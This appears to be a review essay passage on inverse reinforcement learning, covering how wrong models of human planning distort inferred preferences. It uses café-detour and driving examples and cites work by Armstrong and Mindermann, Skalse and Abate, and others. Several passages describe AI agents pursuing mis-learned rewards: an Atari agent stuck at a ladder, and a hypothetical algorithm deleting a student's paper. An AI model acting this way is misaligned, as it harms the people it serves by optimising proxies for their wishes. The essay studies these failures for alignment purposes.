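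The same difficulty arises in interpreting the paths of museum visitors. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward function to 18 of 26 recorded walks through a ceramics gallery, based on the visitors' position and their distance from each of 13 exhibits. They had first tested the method on an artificial grid with a known reward function, where they could measure how much reward a person would lose by acting on the inferred one. In the gallery they could measure only how far the predicted paths strayed from four walks set aside for testing. Two exhibits featured in all eight of the strongest interactions between pairs of exhibits. Visitors may have been drawn to those two, or may have passed them on the way to others. The method doesn't model subgoals, so it has to attribute either pattern to reward.

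Some researchers try to infer a person's mental limits instead. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) use a person's actions to estimate what they pay attention to. This could help identify when a driver misses a turning because she didn't notice it. So far they have applied the method to artificial drivers, not people, in traffic scenes taken from real recordings.

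### Predicting the next trip without knowing what she likes

An algorithm can predict people's actions well without modelling what they want. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write short scripts that would explain someone's behaviour, then works out which scripts are most probable. This method predicted people's actions in a game as accurately as other people did, without reasoning about their goals. For the driver, the script "go past work" would predict her route correctly every time but wouldn't show whether she likes the road.

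The two observers from the start of this section also make similar predictions. After her five long trips, the first, who uses a flat model, gives the long route a 73% chance on the sixth trip, and the second, who allows for a missing route, gives it 99%. Both think the long route is more likely, so a test that scored only their best guess would rate them equally. But the first is almost certain that she enjoys the road, while the second gives that a 52% chance.

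The two observers' predictions diverge if someone shows her the short route. The flat observer still expects her to take the long one 73% of the time, because its model assumes she already knew about the short one. The other observer's estimate drops from 99% to 44%. A value learner that advises people will often change their options in this way, so it needs to predict these cases correctly as well as ordinary trips.

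None of these studies tested that on people. The taxi experiment had a known reward function, but its drivers were simulated. The Wikispeedia players were real, but the game gave them their targets, so a correct guess was not evidence of what they valued. An experiment could combine real people with known rewards by paying participants set amounts for passing certain places in a town they have only partly learned. An algorithm would infer the payments from their routes. The researchers would then show participants the streets they hadn't learned and check whether their routes changed as the inferred payments predicted.

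## Theory of what a wrong model of the person does to inferred preferences

An observer who isn't sure whether people use landmarks to reduce planning effort can build landmark use into the model of the person, let an algorithm learn from data how people plan, or leave planning effort out. Leaving it out is also an assumption, because a flat model treats planning as effortless.

### Every reward function fits some planner

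Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, so watching for longer can't help. Even then, every reward function fits π when paired with some planner, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

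Suppose π takes the woman past the café. These absurd pairs fit her behaviour as well as any sensible one:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these turns regardless.
- Every turn she takes has a reward of 1 and every other turn has a reward of 0, and she always takes the largest immediate reward.
- Every turn she takes has a reward of −1 and every other turn has a reward of 0, and she always takes the smallest immediate reward.
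- Her reward function is the true one with its sign reversed, and her planner works backwards, so she posts letters because she hates posting them.

If a machine's only evidence for its reward function is that it fits the person's behaviour, the machine could do great harm. For any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function that also fits the behaviour and under which that policy incurs at least half of the worst possible loss.

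When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and find that this preference doesn't help. Any pair that fits can generate π by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Given π, it takes only a few more lines of code to write down the pair in which the person wants nothing, or the pairs that reward or punish each turn. The backwards pair is about as simple as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs. A sensible pair probably needs more information, because it has to specify how far the person falls short of their aims in each situation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim without proving it.

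People can judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which wishes are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to fulfil them. These assumptions can't be learned from behaviour alone.

Theories of subgoals help by reducing the number of planning models an observer has to consider. Suppose a woman walks to the post office by way of a café. She may want to go to the café, or it may make her route easier to plan. Both explanations predict the same walks until the post office moves, and different walks afterwards. Devaluation tests use the same logic. No such test can distinguish a planner that maximises a reward from one that minimises the reverse of that reward. The observer also learns little from the move if the woman hasn't heard about it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*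 (2025) studies this problem in general, and treats both an agent's picture of the world and its rewards as only partly revealed by behaviour.

Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the planner. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a potential, which is a number Φ attached to each state:

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

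Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be 5 at the café and zero elsewhere. The woman now gains 4.5 on arriving at the café and loses 5 on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the gain. She would therefore walk the same way as if the café had no value to her.

### Treating means as ends

The café bonus is harmless only because there is a penalty for leaving. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can happen when a learned reward function includes a bonus for useful states but no penalty for leaving them.

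They judge a policy by its average reward per step. The value V* of a state is the total amount by which later rewards exceed the best possible average, if the agent acts optimally from there. A learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − w) r + w V*

Here r is the true reward function, c > 0 only changes the scale, and k only changes the zero point. The degree of conflation, w, is above 0 and at most 1.

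Their example has three states. An agent that tries to leave the common state has a small probability ε at each step of reaching an intermediate state. The intermediate state has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the final goal. The goal gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on gets an average reward of 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. The table shows the effect of 3% conflation, with values measured relative to the common state.

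| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward, w = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Final goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The agent gets a learned reward of 1.9 per step if it stays in the intermediate state and about 1.0 if it keeps moving on. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, conflation of just over 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation has the same result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

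The damage is severe in this example because the agent can't often revisit the high-reward state, and it can stay indefinitely in a state that has high value but a reward well below average. Similarly, if letters were rare, a robot that had learned from the woman to value being at the café might wait there all week.

Standard methods can produce this confusion. They learn from people's choices between short clips of behaviour and assume that people compare only the rewards within each clip. But people also care where a clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps on this basis, then with unlimited data the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01.

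Similarly, in a 2018 experiment with Atari games, an agent trained on a learned reward function for Montezuma's Revenge stayed indefinitely at the top of a ladder that the player has to use on the way to a key. The theorems cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward functions to mix reward and value less neatly than their formula does.

The person in this theory also plans perfectly. A learner that allowed for value would stop mistaking useful states for enjoyable ones, but it would still misread the woman's detour. For a perfect planner who only wants to post a letter, going to the café is slightly worse than taking the direct route, so the café's value can't explain why she goes there. The learner would also need to model the effort of planning.

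### Which errors are tolerable

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that an observer who wrongly assumes the Boltzmann rule will still learn a reward function with the right optimal policies, given unlimited data, as long as the person's most likely action in every state is the best one. The woman could therefore turn towards home by mistake on one walk in five without misleading the observer about the best policy. But if she usually goes by the café to save thought, she breaks the condition, because the direct route is best for someone who cares only about walking time. If the observer instead assumes that people always act optimally, any departure from optimal action can mislead the observer.

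A wrong β is harmless in this setting because it doesn't change the order of the inferred rewards. Suppose the woman takes the café route 27% of the time because it is two minutes longer and her β is 0.5. An observer who assumes β = 2 will conclude that she dislikes the two extra minutes only as much as she actually dislikes half a minute. All her inferred rewards shrink to a quarter of their true size. The same assumption badly misled the earlier observer, who saw only a few of her walks, because that observer had only two fixed reward functions to choose from and so could not shrink the rewards.

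In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be nearly unrelated to the true one. The café potential shows how this could happen. Let Φ be 1,000 at the café, so that arriving earns 900 and leaving, one step later, loses 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the loss is discounted to 900 and the two cancel. At γ = 0.89, it is discounted to 890, so a visit is worth 10, as much as posting the letter.

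This is a worst case, since a sensible observer would never believe that a café visit brings a reward of 900. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the set still includes the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove a negative result, that a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still have a very different reward function. But their proof requires the person to behave oddly at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

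expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The model's error measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones, and c reflects how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Because the reward error on the left is squared, the model's error has to fall to a quarter to halve the guaranteed limit on the reward error. The condition fails when a person acts purely out of habit. If the woman passes the café whatever it is worth to her, c can't be above zero and the formula sets no limit.

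Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people landing a simulated spacecraft and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model could cause a very large error in the reward. However, the reward had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad, and the model became more accurate in every respect at once. Adding a single disputed regularity in human behaviour could instead make a model more accurate in some situations and less accurate in others.

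Skalse and Abate object that the positive result assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which is rare with real data. They also criticise its measure of error, under which rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for visiting the café are very close even though they lead to opposite choices.

Even an observer who correctly models a person's limited foresight can't, in general, identify the best policy for that person from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* for people who ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and for people who discount hyperbolically, for example by dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t.

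In their example, joining a gym is worth −1, exercising afterwards is worth −16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. Beforehand, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. An observer could easily conclude that they wanted the membership for its own sake.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long synthesis of this work, Skalse and Abate also cite evidence that a wrong assumption about which options someone has can be catastrophic. They expect every realistic model of a person to contain some error, whether researchers write it by hand or learn it from data. But a better model can still help a lot. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that the simulated people made Boltzmann choices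 harmed reward inference far more than their irrationality did.

### Learning how people plan

One objection is that a flexible model with enough data would discover habits and planning effort by itself, so none of this psychology needs to be built in. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using 12 kinds of simulated people, some optimal and others shortsighted, overconfident or noisy. Each simulated person moved around grids with seven rewarded squares. The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy.

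Each inferred reward function's score is the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn by following that function. A second test measured how well each method predicted people's actions after the walls had moved. The table gives the average score over all 12 kinds of people and the prediction accuracy for the optimal kind.

| Planner | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
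|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to make Boltzmann choices | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Network that learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Network that started as optimal, then learned | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Network that learned with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact optimal planner, no network | 71.9% | 25.7% |

The network that started with no assumptions predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Because it learned the planner and the rewards together, its "rewards" could be values that led to the right actions only when combined with its own planner. This is an example of the impossibility result, and neither more behaviour of the same kind nor a better network would solve the problem.

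The other two learned planners did well because they had extra information. One was trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the other started from the assumption that people are roughly rational. Data can therefore replace some built-in psychology, but only if someone supplies a normative assumption or examples with known rewards.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the networks' inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. That was true when the exact planner's assumption was right, since it scored 98.1% and the learned planners scored about 87%. But with noisy people who were otherwise optimal, the exact planner scored only 8.7%, and on average the learned planners beat it. The inaccuracy was also partly due to the limits of 2019 networks. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the model of behaviour from data, but its guarantees for more general kinds of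 behaviour require a dataset from people who behave in the same way.

The 2019 tests used only simulated people, each of whom planned the same way in every task. A real person might navigate by landmarks in a new town and by habit at home.

I think the safest way to handle a disputed regularity, such as planning by landmarks, is to include it as one possibility, with a probability that evidence can change. Even a small probability that the driver had never considered the shorter road greatly weakened the case that she enjoyed the longer one. Being certain of the wrong regularity can be as bad as leaving out the right one. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works late into the night and misses the deadline. An algorithm that attributed this behavior to a bias toward immediate reward might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and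 delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

Including more possibilities makes it harder to learn anything from ordinary behaviour, so the observer needs evidence on which the explanations disagree.

### Evidence that separates means from ends

A changed environment can provide such evidence. After three walks by the café, the observer assigned a probability of about 49% to the woman liking the café, 49% to planning effort, and 2% to neither. Suppose someone gives her a map that removes the planning effort, and she takes the direct route three times. With β at 0.5, each of these walks has a probability of 27% if she likes the café and 73% otherwise. The probability of the planning effort explanation rises to 91%, and the other two end at about 4.5% each.

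*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a reward function learned across varied environments can transfer about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour, even if the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal. This requires a single reward function, close to the true one, that explains the behaviour in every environment. If the café is a planning aid, a flat model would not meet this requirement, because it would need a café bonus when she has no map but not when she has one. A learner could treat that mismatch as a sign of planning effort.

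Observing several tasks that share the same reward can help in the same way. If the woman likes the café, she should make a similar detour on her way to the library or the dentist. If she uses it to save planning, she should make the detour mainly when the direct route is unfamiliar. The observer has to assume that she likes the café equally on every errand, although this might well depend on the time of day.

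*GIFT* (2026) warns that reward functions learned from limited data can capture signs of success instead of what the user wants, and proposes reading demonstrations as expressions of a broader intent. She could also tell the observer why she went that way. If she said "I always get lost the other way", that would be strong evidence that planning effort influenced her choice. But people can be wrong about their reasons, and some of the people who collected coloured spheres may have been wrong when they said they had chosen by distance.

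Planning time could distinguish the two explanations without any change to her errand. Suppose her pauses show that the direct route takes only half a minute more thought than the café route, and that she minds a minute of thinking as much as a minute of walking. Counting the extra thought, the direct route takes 10.5 minutes and the café route 12. She would then take the café route with a probability of only 32% if she were just saving planning effort, compared with 73% if she likes the café. Three walks by the café route would favour the explanation that she likes the café by about 12 to 1.

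The tower experiments suggest that such timing is possible, since people paused longer before parts that required more work from a search algorithm. But pauses also reflect distraction and doubt, and none of the reward-inference studies used pauses. The observer would also have to find out how far the woman would walk to avoid a minute of thought, which probably varies from person to person.
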